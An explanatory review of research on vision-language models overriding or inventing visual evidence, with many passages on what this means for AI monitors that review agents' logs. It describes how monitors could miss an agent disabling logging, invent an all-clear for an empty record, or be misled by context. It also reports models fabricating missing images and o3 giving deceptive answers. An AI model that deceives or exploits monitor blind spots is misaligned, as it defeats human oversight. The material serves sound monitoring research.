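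In its reasoning, o4-mini questioned whether the labels on the examples were correct, even when the labels described the count as verified. The researchers then added a hint that the animal in the question had an unusual number of legs. The share of typical answers from o4-mini fell from 97% to 13%, but its accuracy reached only 8.3%. A monitor that expects trouble could similarly flag a record but give the wrong reason.

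With the same hint, GPT-4.1 reached 60.81%, but a model could have scored well by copying the answer from one of the examples. That example showed a five-legged animal, and five was the right answer for 68 of the 91 animals in the test.

*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) reported much larger gains. It used up to 32 examples and five tasks: counting an animal's legs, naming its colour, naming the shape of a traffic sign, judging which way an object faces, and judging where it stands relative to another. With 16 examples, the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL gained 27.2 points on altered pictures and 2.9 on ordinary ones. The 32-billion version gained 15.1 points on altered pictures and lost 1.6 on ordinary ones. On altered leg counts, the 32-billion version's score rose from 4.2% to 35.8%, and Gemma-4-31B's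 rose from 21.3% to 70.1%.

The designs differ mainly in the number and variety of their examples. Vo and colleagues showed only two counts, the usual one and one exception. Wang and colleagues mixed ordinary and altered animals and balanced the examples across every count from one leg to five. This made it unreliable to guess either the usual count or a single exception, so the examples encouraged the model to use the picture.

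Wang and colleagues suggest this explains the weak results in VLMBias. It probably explains part of them, but the two studies also used different models, and nobody has tried the larger set of examples on o4-mini. That model may be unusual in treating the labels as unreliable. Reasoning is unlikely to be the whole cause, since switching it on did not consistently change the gains Wang and colleagues measured.

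They also checked that the examples were not helping merely by making the prompt longer or showing the answer format. On leg counting, with ordinary and altered pictures together, Qwen3-VL 32B scored 32.1% without examples and 54.4% with 16. When blank images replaced the example pictures, it scored 28.4%. Examples of counting plain drawn shapes instead of animals raised its score to 43.5%, about half the full gain. This suggests that the model was partly learning to count what was there, not only learning that the animals in this test were strange.

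The examples also worked when the prompt encouraged the wrong answer. Putting a sentence such as "Dogs typically have 4 legs" before the question lowered accuracy from 33.0% to 28.9%, but adding 16 examples to that prompt raised it to 51.0%. If this carries over to text, an operator who has to describe an agent's normal work could offset some of the harm from that description by including varied examples of departures from it.

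Examples seem to help a model use an ability it already has but do little if it lacks that ability. Small models gained less, and some got worse. Gains were smaller for animals with four or five legs than for those with fewer, and examples did not reliably improve counting of 8 to 16 plain shapes. Prompt length is also a practical problem, because 16 or 32 examples with pictures can take more than 100,000 tokens.

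Accuracy in counting legs on ordinary animals also fell, by 7.0 points for the 32-billion-parameter model and 6.3 for the 235-billion one. The prompts balanced ordinary and altered examples where possible, which may have led the models to expect alterations too often. A loss of this size would be a serious problem in monitoring. If one record in 10,000 were unusual, seven more errors per hundred ordinary records would mean about 700 extra false alarms for each unusual record.

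## Where the evidence is lost inside the model

Tests on altered pictures show what a model answers, but not why. When a model answers that a five-legged dog has four legs, it may have failed to detect the extra leg, or detected it but not used that information in its answer. *Seeing or Knowing?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls the first a perception failure and the second a utilisation failure.

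When a model cannot see a dog's fifth leg, the rarity of five-legged dogs can excuse an answer of four, as it would with a blurred photograph. Rarity does not excuse the same answer from a model that has already picked up the fifth leg. A better image encoder or a zoom tool can help with the first failure but does little for the second. The second is more worrying for monitors because most of what they read is text, which reaches a language model without passing through an image encoder.

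### How an image becomes tokens

A language model reads tokens and represents each one as a vector, which is a list of numbers. Most vision-language models turn an image into tokens and then into an answer as follows:

1. A separate network, the vision encoder, divides the image into small patches and produces a vector for each.
2. A projector converts these vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. The results are visual tokens.
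3. The language model takes in the visual tokens together with the tokens of the question and updates all their vectors, layer by layer. In each layer, components called attention heads move information between tokens, and a component called the MLP then processes each token separately.
4. After the final layer, the model uses the vector of the last token to give every possible next token a score, called a logit. It converts the scores into probabilities and picks its answer from them.

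Information about an extra leg can disappear at any of these steps. The encoder may drop it, or the attention heads may not pass it on to the last token. It may also reach the last token but be outweighed by the model's expectation of the usual number of legs. Li and colleagues accept from earlier research that encoders discard fine textures and small objects. The dispute is about whether encoders also discard coarser details, such as legs and colours.

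### Reading the leg count with a probe

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal vectors while leaving the model unchanged. If the probe can tell four-legged animals from five-legged ones, the vectors must contain information that distinguishes the two.

Vo and colleagues tried this on LLaVA-OneVision-S, a very small model whose language part has half a billion parameters. They generated 6,594 pictures of mammals with four or five legs, trained a logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, on most of them, and tested it on 696 pictures not used in training. They repeated the experiment with plain drawings of four or five rectangles. Guessing would score 50%.

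| Source of the answer | Animals, 4 or 5 legs | Rectangles, 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the vision encoder | 95.26% | 99.42% |
| Probe after the projector | 91.24% | 98.41% |
| Probe on the last layer of the language model | 89.08% | 100.00% |
| The model's own answer | 49.71% | 65.52% |

The model answered "four" for 99.43% of the five-legged animals, although a simple classifier could usually identify them from the same model's vectors. Vo and colleagues conclude that the encoder detects the extra leg and the language model overrides it with memorised knowledge.

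The first half of that conclusion is well supported, at least for this model, but the rectangle results make the second half weaker. There is no expected number of rectangles in a drawing, yet the model still scored 34 points below the probe on its last layer, compared with 39 points below on the animals. So most of the gap could arise without any expectation, because a tiny model is bad at turning what it has encoded into a number. Expectation better explains why nearly all the answers were "four".

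A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it or has worked out a count. The probe learned this one distinction from 5,598 labelled pictures, whereas the model had no such training. The probe may not even rely on the legs, since an image generator added the fifth legs and its edits may have left other traces. When Vo and colleagues cropped the pictures to the lower half, the probe on the encoder still scored 96%. The clue is therefore near the legs, but it could be a trace of the editing.

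### Rebuilding the picture from the model's tokens

Li and colleagues used a more direct method to find out what the tokens contain. They trained a second system to turn the visual tokens from a model's last layer back into a picture. This second system had learned only from ordinary photographs, so it should draw extra legs only if the tokens contained them.

Three small models, Gemma-4-E2B, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and Qwen3.5-4B, scored close to zero when asked how many legs the altered animals from VLMBias had. Two people counted the legs in the rebuilt pictures and found the altered number in 97.8%, 93.4% and 97.8% of cases. The rebuilt pictures lost fine texture but kept the animal's shape, pose and main colours.

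This is strong evidence that the extra leg gets through the encoder. It also answers the worry about editing traces, because people could see the leg in the rebuilt picture. But that picture can contain five legs without anything in the model having counted them, just as a photocopy can. The model may therefore fail between seeing and using, where it has all the visual information but never turns it into a number. Li and colleagues count this as a failure of use. The equivalent for a monitor would be having every line of a log but never working out what the lines mean together.

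### Following the count to the answer

The answer comes from the last token, so a stricter test is whether the true count reaches that token. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026) trained a separate probe for every layer to read a number from one to nine from the last token's vector. When the model had given the typical count for an altered picture, an accurate probe at some middle layer gave the true count a probability above 50% in 49.8% of cases for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 62.5% for the 7-billion-parameter version. In later layers, the typical count replaced the true one.

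In roughly half of the failures or more, probes could read the right number shortly before the model gave the wrong one. In the rest, the probes did not find it clearly. The model may never have computed it, or the probes may have missed it.

Information that can be read from inside the model may still not affect its answer. To test whether it does, Zhou and colleagues used 197 pairs of ordinary and altered pictures. The 3-billion-parameter model got 138 of the ordinary pictures right, but only 6 of the altered ones. The researchers ran it on an ordinary picture and, at one layer, replaced the last token's vector with the vector from the altered picture. They then let the model finish and measured how far its scores had moved towards the altered count. This technique, called activation patching, tests cause and effect because they changed nothing else in the run.

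Replacing the vector in the early and middle layers did almost nothing. The effect began at around layers 21 to 23 of 36 and more than tripled at layer 27, almost entirely in that layer's attention step. The model therefore did not answer mainly from the count that the probes could read in the middle layers. The evidence that affected its answer seems to have reached the last token later.

Even then, the evidence had little effect. Replacing the vector at the final layer gives the model the same scores as the altered picture would, and this changed the gap between the two counts by only 0.301 logits on average. Logits are logarithms of odds, so the altered picture multiplied the odds of the true count against the typical one by about 1.35. By Bayes' rule, a clearly visible extra leg should have multiplied those odds many times over, so the model gave this strong evidence very little weight.

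Zhou and colleagues did the patching only on this 3-billion-parameter model. In two 7-billion-parameter models, they found a similar late link between the internal count and the answer, but they measured only a correlation.

### Turning up attention to the legs

If models have the evidence but don't use it, increasing their attention to it should reduce errors. *CounterCount* first measured the attention from the last token to the parts the model had to count. This attention was 35.2% higher for correct answers than for wrong ones in Qwen3-VL-8B, and 19.6% higher in Gemma-3-4B. The difference alone does not show that low attention causes errors, because parts that are hard to make out could cause both.

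The researchers therefore changed the attention directly. In selected heads, they doubled or tripled the weight on the counted parts before the model rescaled the attention weights to add up to one. In some versions, they also hid the rest of the image from those heads. Accuracy on altered pictures rose in all 14 open-weight models, by 3.3 points on average and at most 5.8.

The gains suggest that the models were not using evidence they had, since the method adds no new information to the picture. But the gains are small compared with the 42-point drop between ordinary and altered pictures. They are probably close to the best this method can do, because the researchers tried twelve settings, kept the best one for each model, and used hand-drawn boxes to mark the relevant part. The operator of a monitor would rarely have such a box. If lack of attention were the whole problem, pointing the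 model at the legs should have helped much more.

### Blue strawberries

*Pixels Versus Priors* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) found models making the opposite mistake. The researchers built Visual CounterFact, a dataset of objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry, and pairs of objects with their sizes reversed, such as a fly bigger than a strawberry. They asked three 7-billion-parameter models either about the object shown ("What color is this strawberry?") or about the general case ("What color are most strawberries?").

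The models answered the first question about the recoloured objects correctly more than 80% of the time. They scored 84% to 87% on the general question with an ordinary picture, but 38% to 47% with a recoloured one. They had the right knowledge, but often answered "blue" because the strawberry in the picture was blue.

*When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports the same result for odd scenes. The researchers showed models a wolf howling at the sun, for example, and asked them to complete the sentence "The wolf is howling at the". The models chose the common-sense word when they had no picture, but preferred it only about a quarter of the time when they had one.

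Ortu and colleagues traced the conflict between the image and common knowledge to a small number of attention heads, mostly in the last layers. They selected the 20 heads that most favoured common knowledge and the 20 that most favoured the image. Strengthening the first group while weakening the second raised the share of common-sense answers in LLaVA-NeXT from 27% to 74%, and doing the reverse lowered it to 16%. Changing 100 randomly chosen heads made little difference. Weakening the image-favouring heads did not change the models' accuracy on an ordinary test of which objects are in a picture, so these heads seem to matter mainly when the image and common knowledge disagree.

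In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) asked whether models use the same parts to report an object's colour in an image and its usual colour. They showed a recoloured object to five models with 3 to 10 billion parameters and asked what colour it was "here" or what colour it "usually" was. They then patched activations from one run into the other to find the attention heads that affected the choice. These made up 2.5% to 4.8% of all heads, and most were in the second half of the network.

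Patching shows that a component can change an answer. To test whether the answer depends on it, the researchers set the outputs of the most influential heads to zero. This switched 68% to 96% of the answers about the usual colour to the colour in the picture, but changed only 0.8% to 7.5% of the answers about the colour shown. In these models, then, recalling the usual colour when the picture shows a different one depends on a special set of heads, while reporting the visible colour does not.

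This seems to contradict the leg counts, where the model ignores the picture and gives the usual number. One likely reason for the difference is that a wrong colour is easier to notice than a wrong count, as GPT-5's results on PriVE-Bench suggested. Li and colleagues saw both patterns in the same models, which relied more on the image for colour and size and more on prior knowledge for count and weight.

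The method also explains part of the difference, because Lietzow and colleagues analysed only cases in which the model answered both questions correctly. This excludes cases where it overlooked the odd detail. They repeated the test on odd scenes, such as a snowplough clearing sand, and found similar but weaker results, with only 17 to 33 examples per model. They did not test counts, so it is unclear whether removing the same heads would also correct a wrong count of legs.

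The strawberry results suggest another way a monitor could go wrong. When asked whether an action is usual for an agent, it might judge what is usual from the record it is reviewing. An agent that switched off its logs fifty times in one run could then look normal.

### Steering a model towards the evidence

If a model's choice between image and knowledge depends on a few components, researchers may be able to control that choice. Golovanevsky and colleagues did this with a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to the model's internal vectors while it runs. To compute it, they subtracted the model's internal vector for the question about "most" strawberries from its vector for the question about "this" strawberry, and averaged the differences over many pictures. Adding the steering vector changed 92.5% of colour answers and 74.6% of size answers from the usual answer to the one in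 the image.

Li and colleagues set a harder test, in which the same model had to follow the image when told to use it and follow its own knowledge when told to ignore the image. Six unmodified models did both on only 14.7% of examples. Replacing the instruction with a learned steering direction raised the figure to 37.7%. A random direction reduced it to 5.9%, so the gain depended on the learned direction. Retraining the models on one type of question raised the figure to 52.7% across all types, but counting remained one of the weakest types.

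These results show that the balance between evidence and expectation can be adjusted in small models. Adjusting it in a monitor would require access to the model's internal vectors, which companies do not normally give to customers who use their models over the internet. Pushing a monitor towards the evidence in every case would also be risky, because it relies on its expectations of what is normal to detect anything unusual.

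### Evidence that models fail to see

Researchers need a model's weights to study its internals, so all the internal studies so far used open models, most with 12 billion parameters or fewer. The evidence about the strongest models comes only from their answers, and in those models the failure to see looks more important.

*Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang et al., 2026) tested 28 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, on 1,116 questions about laboratory data such as spectra, gels and microscope images. The best score was 54.9%. The researchers sorted each model's wrong answers by main cause. In the median model, 33.4% of the errors came from limited visual precision, such as misreading a value from a curve, and 21.5% came from prior knowledge that overrode the image. Most of the rest were reasoning errors, such as drawing a stronger conclusion than the data allowed.

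The researchers gave eleven of the models tools, and all eleven improved, though the best score rose only to 56.1%. Of the 706 corrections they traced to specific tool uses, 37.3% came from analysing the image with code. Measuring the picture more exactly sometimes fixed the answer, as we would expect if the model had not seen the detail well enough.

The comparison between 33.4% and 21.5% does not settle the dispute about altered pictures. Most laboratory results do not contradict what a model expects, so expectation has fewer chances to cause an error than in a test built around five-legged dogs. Reading an exact value from a spectrum also depends on the kind of fine detail that both sides agree encoders handle badly. The two causes can also combine, since a model that cannot read a value may fall back on the one it expects, and its written answer may not show which problem came first.

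Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, used optical illusions to try to separate errors caused by memory from errors caused by trouble seeing. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two equal circles look different because of the circles around them. A model that has memorised the illusion will answer that they are equal. The researchers also made versions in which the two circles differ, and control versions of both without the surrounding circles. A model that misses the difference only when the illusion is present is probably relying on memory, while one that also misses it in the control probably has trouble seeing it.

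GPT-5's accuracy fell from 91.72% on the classic illusions to 4.45% on the changed ones, and from 96.55% to 52.24% on the controls. Because the first drop is almost twice as large as the second, the researchers describe GPT-5 as a case of memory overriding the image. But GPT-5 still failed on almost half of the changed controls, where it had no familiar illusion to recall, so poor vision probably explains a good part of its errors.

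Other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.1's accuracy depended on how strongly the researchers had changed the figure, which suggests that memory and perception were competing. In the Qwen models, the illusion made less difference than the change, and the researchers attribute the models' errors to limits in visual processing. That explanation is doubtful for the smallest, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which gave the same answer to a question and its opposite 47% of the time, so it may have had as much trouble understanding the questions as seeing the pictures.

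No single explanation fits all these results. When small models get coarse details wrong, the evidence favours the view that they encode the details but fail to use them, though part of the problem may be that they count poorly. For fine details, and for many of the strongest models' errors on scientific images, failure to encode the details is at least as important. This distinction helps explain why zooming in did so little for o4-mini on the altered animals, whose legs were already large and clear.

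### From images to written logs

Monitors mostly read text, so it matters whether models neglect written evidence the way they neglect images. Li and colleagues tested this with 3,049 altered pictures and a sentence for each that stated the same odd fact. They told six models with up to 9 billion parameters either to consider only the evidence or to ignore it. They checked whether each model gave a higher probability to the answer in the evidence or to the usual one.

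| Result | Image | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the evidence when told to | 45.7% | 73.9% |
| Ignored the evidence when told to | 68.9% | 69.5% |
| Did both on the same example | 14.7% | 43.4% |

The models were about equally good at ignoring images and sentences, but much better at following sentences than images. When following images, they did slightly worse than guessing between the two answers. The figures imply that the models preferred the same answer whatever the instruction in about 85% of the image examples and about 57% of the sentence examples. The advantage of text was larger in the bigger model of each family. In Qwen3.5, for example, it grew from 18.0 points at 4 billion parameters to 55.8 at 9 billion.

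This is a good reason not to apply error rates measured on altered pictures to monitors that read logs. A model that overlooks a fifth leg in a photograph may well notice an odd command in a log, particularly since written commands don't pass through an image encoder, where they could be lost.

However, the comparison probably makes text look too easy. Li and colleagues call the text result an upper bound because each sentence states the odd fact outright. Few logs are that explicit. For example, an agent might turn off logging by changing one value in a long configuration file, and the monitor would have to work out what the change meant. That may be more like counting legs in a picture than reading a sentence that gives the number. Even when the fact was spelled out and the models were told to use nothing else, they still preferred the usual answer about a quarter of the time.

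The operator of an open-weight monitor could test for this failure by training a probe to recognise one kind of event, such as an agent turning off logging, and running it on records that the monitor had passed as normal. If the probe often found the event in those records, the monitor had probably encoded the evidence without using it.

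## Descriptions of images that were never supplied

When a model is asked about an image that was never supplied, it has only the question and its expectations to go on, and it should say that no image is attached. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) found in *Mirage* that leading models often describe the missing image instead. They call such a description a mirage if it contains no sign of doubt. They use "hallucination" for false details added to a real task, such as an invented citation in an essay, whereas in a mirage the model invents the input itself.

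### Questions with no picture attached

Their test, Phantom-0, has 200 questions in 20 categories, from X-rays to paintings. Each question asks about a picture that was not supplied, for example "What is the license plate number shown?" The researchers used the API, the interface through which other software calls a model, to send the questions to versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5 then checked each response and counted it as a mirage unless it mentioned the missing image or expressed some uncertainty.

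On average, the models produced mirages more than 60% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas number plate, BYR 3342, and reported exactly 98 people in a crowd. Asked what tissue was on a microscope slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, both with textbook detail. Either answer would look like a normal report to someone who hadn't seen the other.

The rate rose to between 90% and 100% for most models when the researchers added a common instruction, "Base your statements on the visual evidence in the data." The instruction is meant to keep a model to the evidence, but it also implies that visual evidence was supplied. Models reported the missing picture more often in consumer chat apps than through the API, until the researchers stated in the prompt that there was one attachment. A monitor's prompt is likely to have the same effect, because it usually includes a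 statement that a record follows, whether or not the record has loaded.

Training can reduce the problem. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test that asked models about scientific charts after all the charts had been removed. The older o3 gave deceptive answers 87% of the time. GPT-5's reasoning version, which OpenAI had rewarded for admitting when it could not complete a task, did so 9% of the time. But GPT-5 produced mirages on Phantom-0, so a low rate on one set of questions may not carry over to another.

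The required answer format also matters. According to OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), GPT-5.2 Thinking at first seemed more willing than earlier models to invent answers about missing images. This was partly because some prompts had strict format requirements, such as "Only output an integer", and the model prioritized following them. A monitor that must return a suspicion score from 1 to 10 is in much the same position, unless its operator also lets it report a missing record.

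### Invented findings of disease

To see what models invent, Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, including a chest X-ray, a brain scan and a photograph of a mole. The prompt stated that one image was attached, but none was. They repeated each request 200 times. "Normal" was among the most common single answers, but diagnoses of disease were considerably more common in total. The diseases included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs emergency treatment.

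The expected answer can be an alarming one. The prompt asked for a "final diagnosis" of "my" scan, and people who ask that are often ill. Medical pictures in books and on websites also show disease more often than a clinic's ordinary scans do. The skew toward disease may therefore reflect this particular request, and the researchers tested it on only one model. In response to a Phantom-0 question about whether a chest X-ray had any abnormal findings, GPT-5 invented a healthy one.

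A monitor given an empty log might invent sabotage if its prompt describes sabotage at length, or uneventful activity if its prompt describes routine maintenance. The operator would probably discover the invented sabotage quickly, because a reviewer would open the log and find nothing in it, but an invented all-clear would never reach a reviewer.

Judges that are told they lack part of the evidence can also be too suspicious. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), a judge saw a customer-support agent's goal and final answer but none of the steps in between. The prompt stated that being unable to see the steps was not evidence of a failure, but the judge still had a false-alarm rate of 33%.

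### A text-only model that beat radiologists

Mirages often lead to correct answers, which makes them harder to catch. Asadi and colleagues ran four models on six well-known benchmarks without the images, and the models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy on average.

That figure gives the models credit for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) corrects for this by subtracting the score expected from chance:

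share kept = (accuracy without images − chance) / (accuracy with images − chance)

One small model's shares on two benchmarks were 83% and 85% before the correction, and 27% and 66% after it. The correction also matters for larger models. On MedXpertQA-MM, a medical benchmark with five options per question, GPT-5.1 scored 43.9% without images and 65.5% with them, so it kept 67% of its score without images, or 52% after the correction. Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.9% and 77.8%, and its share falls from 49% to 31%. It gained 39.9 points from the images, more than it scored without them, although Asadi and colleagues write that every model scored more without images than it gained from having them. Models can answer many of these questions from the text, though fewer than the headline figure suggests.

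The researchers then tested how well a model could answer from text alone. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model that cannot process images, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a very large chest X-ray benchmark, with the X-rays removed. On new test questions, the model beat all the leading image-reading models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that described findings in the missing X-rays, and some of these explanations were indistinguishable from the benchmark's own.

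A model that cannot see X-rays can only have scored highest on ReXVQA because the questions and answer options give away many of the answers. A high score is therefore poor evidence that any model can read an X-ray. The small model had trained on 100,000 questions from the same source, which the radiologists had not, and its win does not show that the models it beat ignored the images.

Tests of monitors could have the same flaw. If the people who write synthetic attacks give the harmful runs more dramatic task descriptions, a monitor could score well without reading what the agent did. Running the monitor on the same test with the agent's actions removed would reveal this, because its score would stay above chance.

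Asadi and colleagues propose a similar clean-up for image benchmarks, called B-Clean, which discards every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. This removed 74–77% of the questions from three benchmarks and changed the ranking of the models on two of them. It probably discards too much, since if three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on about half the questions.

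With the images, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the questions B-Clean kept from MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, compared with 61.5% on the full set. Random guessing among five options would give 20%. One likely reason for the low score is that B-Clean keeps the questions a model gets wrong without the images, so the cleaned benchmark works rather like a set of altered pictures, in which the answer a model expects is wrong.

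### Telling the model to guess

Benchmark builders often look for questions that don't need an image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 the same questions with this instruction and with the image left out without comment. Its accuracy was lower on all three benchmarks when it was told to guess. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, it did better without the instruction in 23 subjects and worse in five.

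They suggest that the model reasons cautiously from the question when told to guess, but also picks up patterns in the benchmark, without mentioning them, when it behaves as though the image were there. It may have learned some of these patterns in training, since naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images.

This is plausible, but the evidence comes from one model, and the instruction to guess also included a request to write down a reason, which could have changed the answers too. Asadi and colleagues did not examine the model's internals, and they describe their account of the mechanism as inferential.

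Whatever the mechanism, testers who ask a model to guess underestimate how many questions it can answer without the evidence. To find out what a monitor reports without a record, they should leave the record out and not tell the monitor that it is missing.

### Looking for mirages when the image is there

A model that can write a convincing report without an image might also ignore an image it does receive. The report alone would not reveal this, so *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of it in the internal vectors of two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL.

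A probe needs labelled examples, but nobody knows for certain which responses ignored the image. The researchers therefore used a proxy, running each question with and without its image:

- If both runs gave the same answer in similar words, they labelled the response with the image "mirage-like".
- If the model admitted in the run without the image that it could not see one, they labelled the response with the image "non-mirage-like".
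- They set aside the remaining cases as ambiguous.

They also had GPT-4o-mini reword each question four times, and they paired versions of the same question that received opposite labels. This made it harder for a probe to succeed by recognising the topic.

Linear probes trained on these pairs, using the main vectors passed between the models' layers, identified the label 57–75% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A classifier that used only the words of the response scored 45–67%. The probes therefore seem to detect something beyond wording, but the margin is modest and some of the datasets are tiny. On one benchmark, with only 18 examples from Ovis, the word classifier scored 67% and a probe on the model's MLP outputs scored 63%.

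Probes on the difference between the vectors with and without the image did much better, at 71–97%. The labels also come from comparing the runs with and without the image, so this result is less impressive than it looks.

The larger problem is that both of the proxy's labels can be wrong. A model that expects healthy lungs may examine an X-ray carefully and find healthy lungs. It would give the same answer without the image, so the proxy may label its careful reading a mirage. The proxy can also miss a mirage, since a model that admits it has no image in one run may still ignore the image in the other. Nearly all the records a monitor reads are routine, and the proxy would be least reliable on these because a careful reading usually agrees with a blind guess.

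Ben-Levi and colleagues also suggest there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from the text alone, and in the other it forms something like a false image internally. Their main evidence is that the probes worked best on a radiology benchmark whose short questions reveal little about the answer. They call this distinction a hypothesis and acknowledge that their results are correlational.

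### Missing input as a test of a monitor

*MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) tested 26 models as judges of answers about pictures. Each model graded the answers on a scale of 1 to 10, then graded them again with a black image in place of the picture. The paper measured the drop in grade as a fraction of the largest possible drop, so a fall from 9 to 1 counts as 1 and a fall from 9 to 7 counts as 0.25.

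| Judge | Picture replaced by black image | Question removed as well |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| o3 | 0.28 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Average of all judges | 0.29 | 0.55 |

GPT-5.1 still gave most of its original score even when it had neither the picture nor the question to check the answer against. Gemini 3 Pro was the strictest judge, although it readily invented images on Phantom-0. This may be because judging encourages more care than answering, or because a black image is easier to notice than a missing one. Letting judges answer "N/A" did not solve the problem. The three judges with this option used it on 6.5% to 26.1% of all the test's cases, and when they still graded a case with missing input, they lowered their scores no more than before.

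A judge that reacts to a blank image can detect that the image is missing, but it may still make little use of an image when there is one. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, found that four proprietary judges changed their verdict in 77% of cases when the image was blank, but only 57% when it was the wrong image. They recommend also planting a false statement about the real image and checking whether the judge marks it down. The equivalent test for a monitor would be to add one false claim to a summary of a real log.

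Wrong input may be harder to catch than missing input. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that training cut the rate of answers to blank or wrong images from 45–88% to 3–18%. The trained models stopped answering about blank images, and the remaining errors came from wrong images of the same general type. They also declined to answer about some valid images. A monitor might similarly notice an empty file but accept a log from a different run that was similar.

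These studies all used images. There appears to be no published test in which a monitor's log silently fails to load. The closest text experiment, in *Claw-Eval* (2026), added evidence instead of removing it. A judge read transcripts of agents' runs, first without server logs and then with complete ones, and missed the same 12 of 27 safety violations both times. Fixed rules applied to those logs caught the violations, so the judge had the evidence it needed the second time but did not use it.

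A fluent report therefore doesn't prove that the monitor received the record, and even if the record loaded correctly, the monitor may not have used it. Ordinary software can check that a log has arrived, is complete and belongs to the right run. To test the monitor itself, the operator could occasionally send it an empty log and count how often it reports a normal run.

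## Unusual events in surveillance video

Video anomaly detection means finding the moments in a video when something unusual happens, such as a robbery or a car driving the wrong way. It is closer to an AI monitor's job than the picture tests are, because the system goes through long stretches of ordinary activity without being told where to look.

One common dataset, UCF-Crime, contains 1,900 surveillance videos covering 13 kinds of incident, from shoplifting to explosions. Researchers usually report a detector's AUC, the probability that it scores a random abnormal frame above a random normal one. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%. AUC does not depend on the alarm threshold, so a detector with a high AUC can still miss most crimes if its threshold is too high.

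### Two ways to score a clip

One way to score a clip is to show a vision-language model frames from it and ask whether anything is wrong. Another is to have the model describe the frames and a language model rate the description. If the description leaves out a fight, the rating won't reflect it.

The other way is to compare the clip with phrases. A pair of encoders turns pictures and phrases into vectors, so that a picture and a phrase that fits it have similar vectors. Yin, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, have a language model write 20 phrases for each kind of anomaly and 20 for normal scenes. Their system measures how similar a frame is to each phrase and averages the best-matching half on each side. If *a* is the result for the abnormal phrases and *n* the result for the normal ones, the basic score is:

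score = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = (0.9 × a − n) / 0.03

The system repeats this for every kind of anomaly and keeps the highest score. The factor of 0.9 makes it slightly harder for the abnormal side to win, and dividing by 0.03 makes small differences count. Here is the calculation with invented similarities:

| Clip | a | n | 0.9a − n | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people talk in a corridor | 0.22 | 0.24 | −0.042 | 0.20 |
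| Two people fight in a corridor | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.030 | 0.73 |
| The same fight, with several normal phrases about sparring | 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.030 | 0.27 |

The last two rows use the same video, so the fight's score drops from 0.73 to 0.27 only because the description of normal life now includes something that looks like a fight.

### Crimes described as ordinary scenes

In *Chain-of-Anomaly Thoughts with Large Vision-Language Models*, Domingos, Pereira and colleagues (2025) report that large vision-language models often describe a crime as an ordinary scene when asked directly for anomalies. They call this normality bias and link it to training data, in which safe, common scenes far outnumber crime footage.

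*Context-structured Video Anomaly Detection with Large Vision-Language Models* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, mistook a fight in a subway for typical activity in a public space and a shop theft for an ordinary retail scene. The model detected 51% of the abnormal videos in the UCF-Crime test set, with almost no false alarms. On UBnormal, a set of computer-animated scenes, it detected 20%.

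In *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Surveillance?*, Yao, Danesh Pazho and colleagues (2026) found that the bias was even stronger in Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They cut surveillance footage into clips of one to three seconds and asked the model whether each contained anomalous behaviour. On the ShanghaiTech dataset, the model was nearly always right when it flagged a clip, but with most prompts it caught fewer than one anomaly in ten.

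This pattern could mean that the model detects the event but tends not to report it, like the people who searched for rare targets, or that it cannot tell the event from normal activity. Kim and colleagues' results suggest the first explanation for UCF-Crime and the second for UBnormal. On UCF-Crime, the model's AUC was 81.5%, so its scores separated many of the crimes it had labelled normal from normal activity, and a lower threshold would have caught more of them. On UBnormal, the AUC was 59%, not far above guessing, so no threshold would have worked well.

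Both models are small and date from 2025. Stronger models may well do better, but these studies did not test them.

### Telling the model to look for crime

Domingos and colleagues tried to correct the bias with a dialogue between three AI roles. A "witness", which can see the video, answers questions from a "detective", and a "supervisor" chooses the topics. After some neutral questions, the witness has to answer a fixed set of questions about crime, and the supervisor gives the verdict.

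With Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the witness, the best version raised the F1 score for detecting anomalies on UCF-Crime from 40.28% to 52.08%. On a set of sharper videos, it raised the score from 78.88% to 87.77%. Picture quality may therefore matter more than the bias, although the second set also includes videos from another source.

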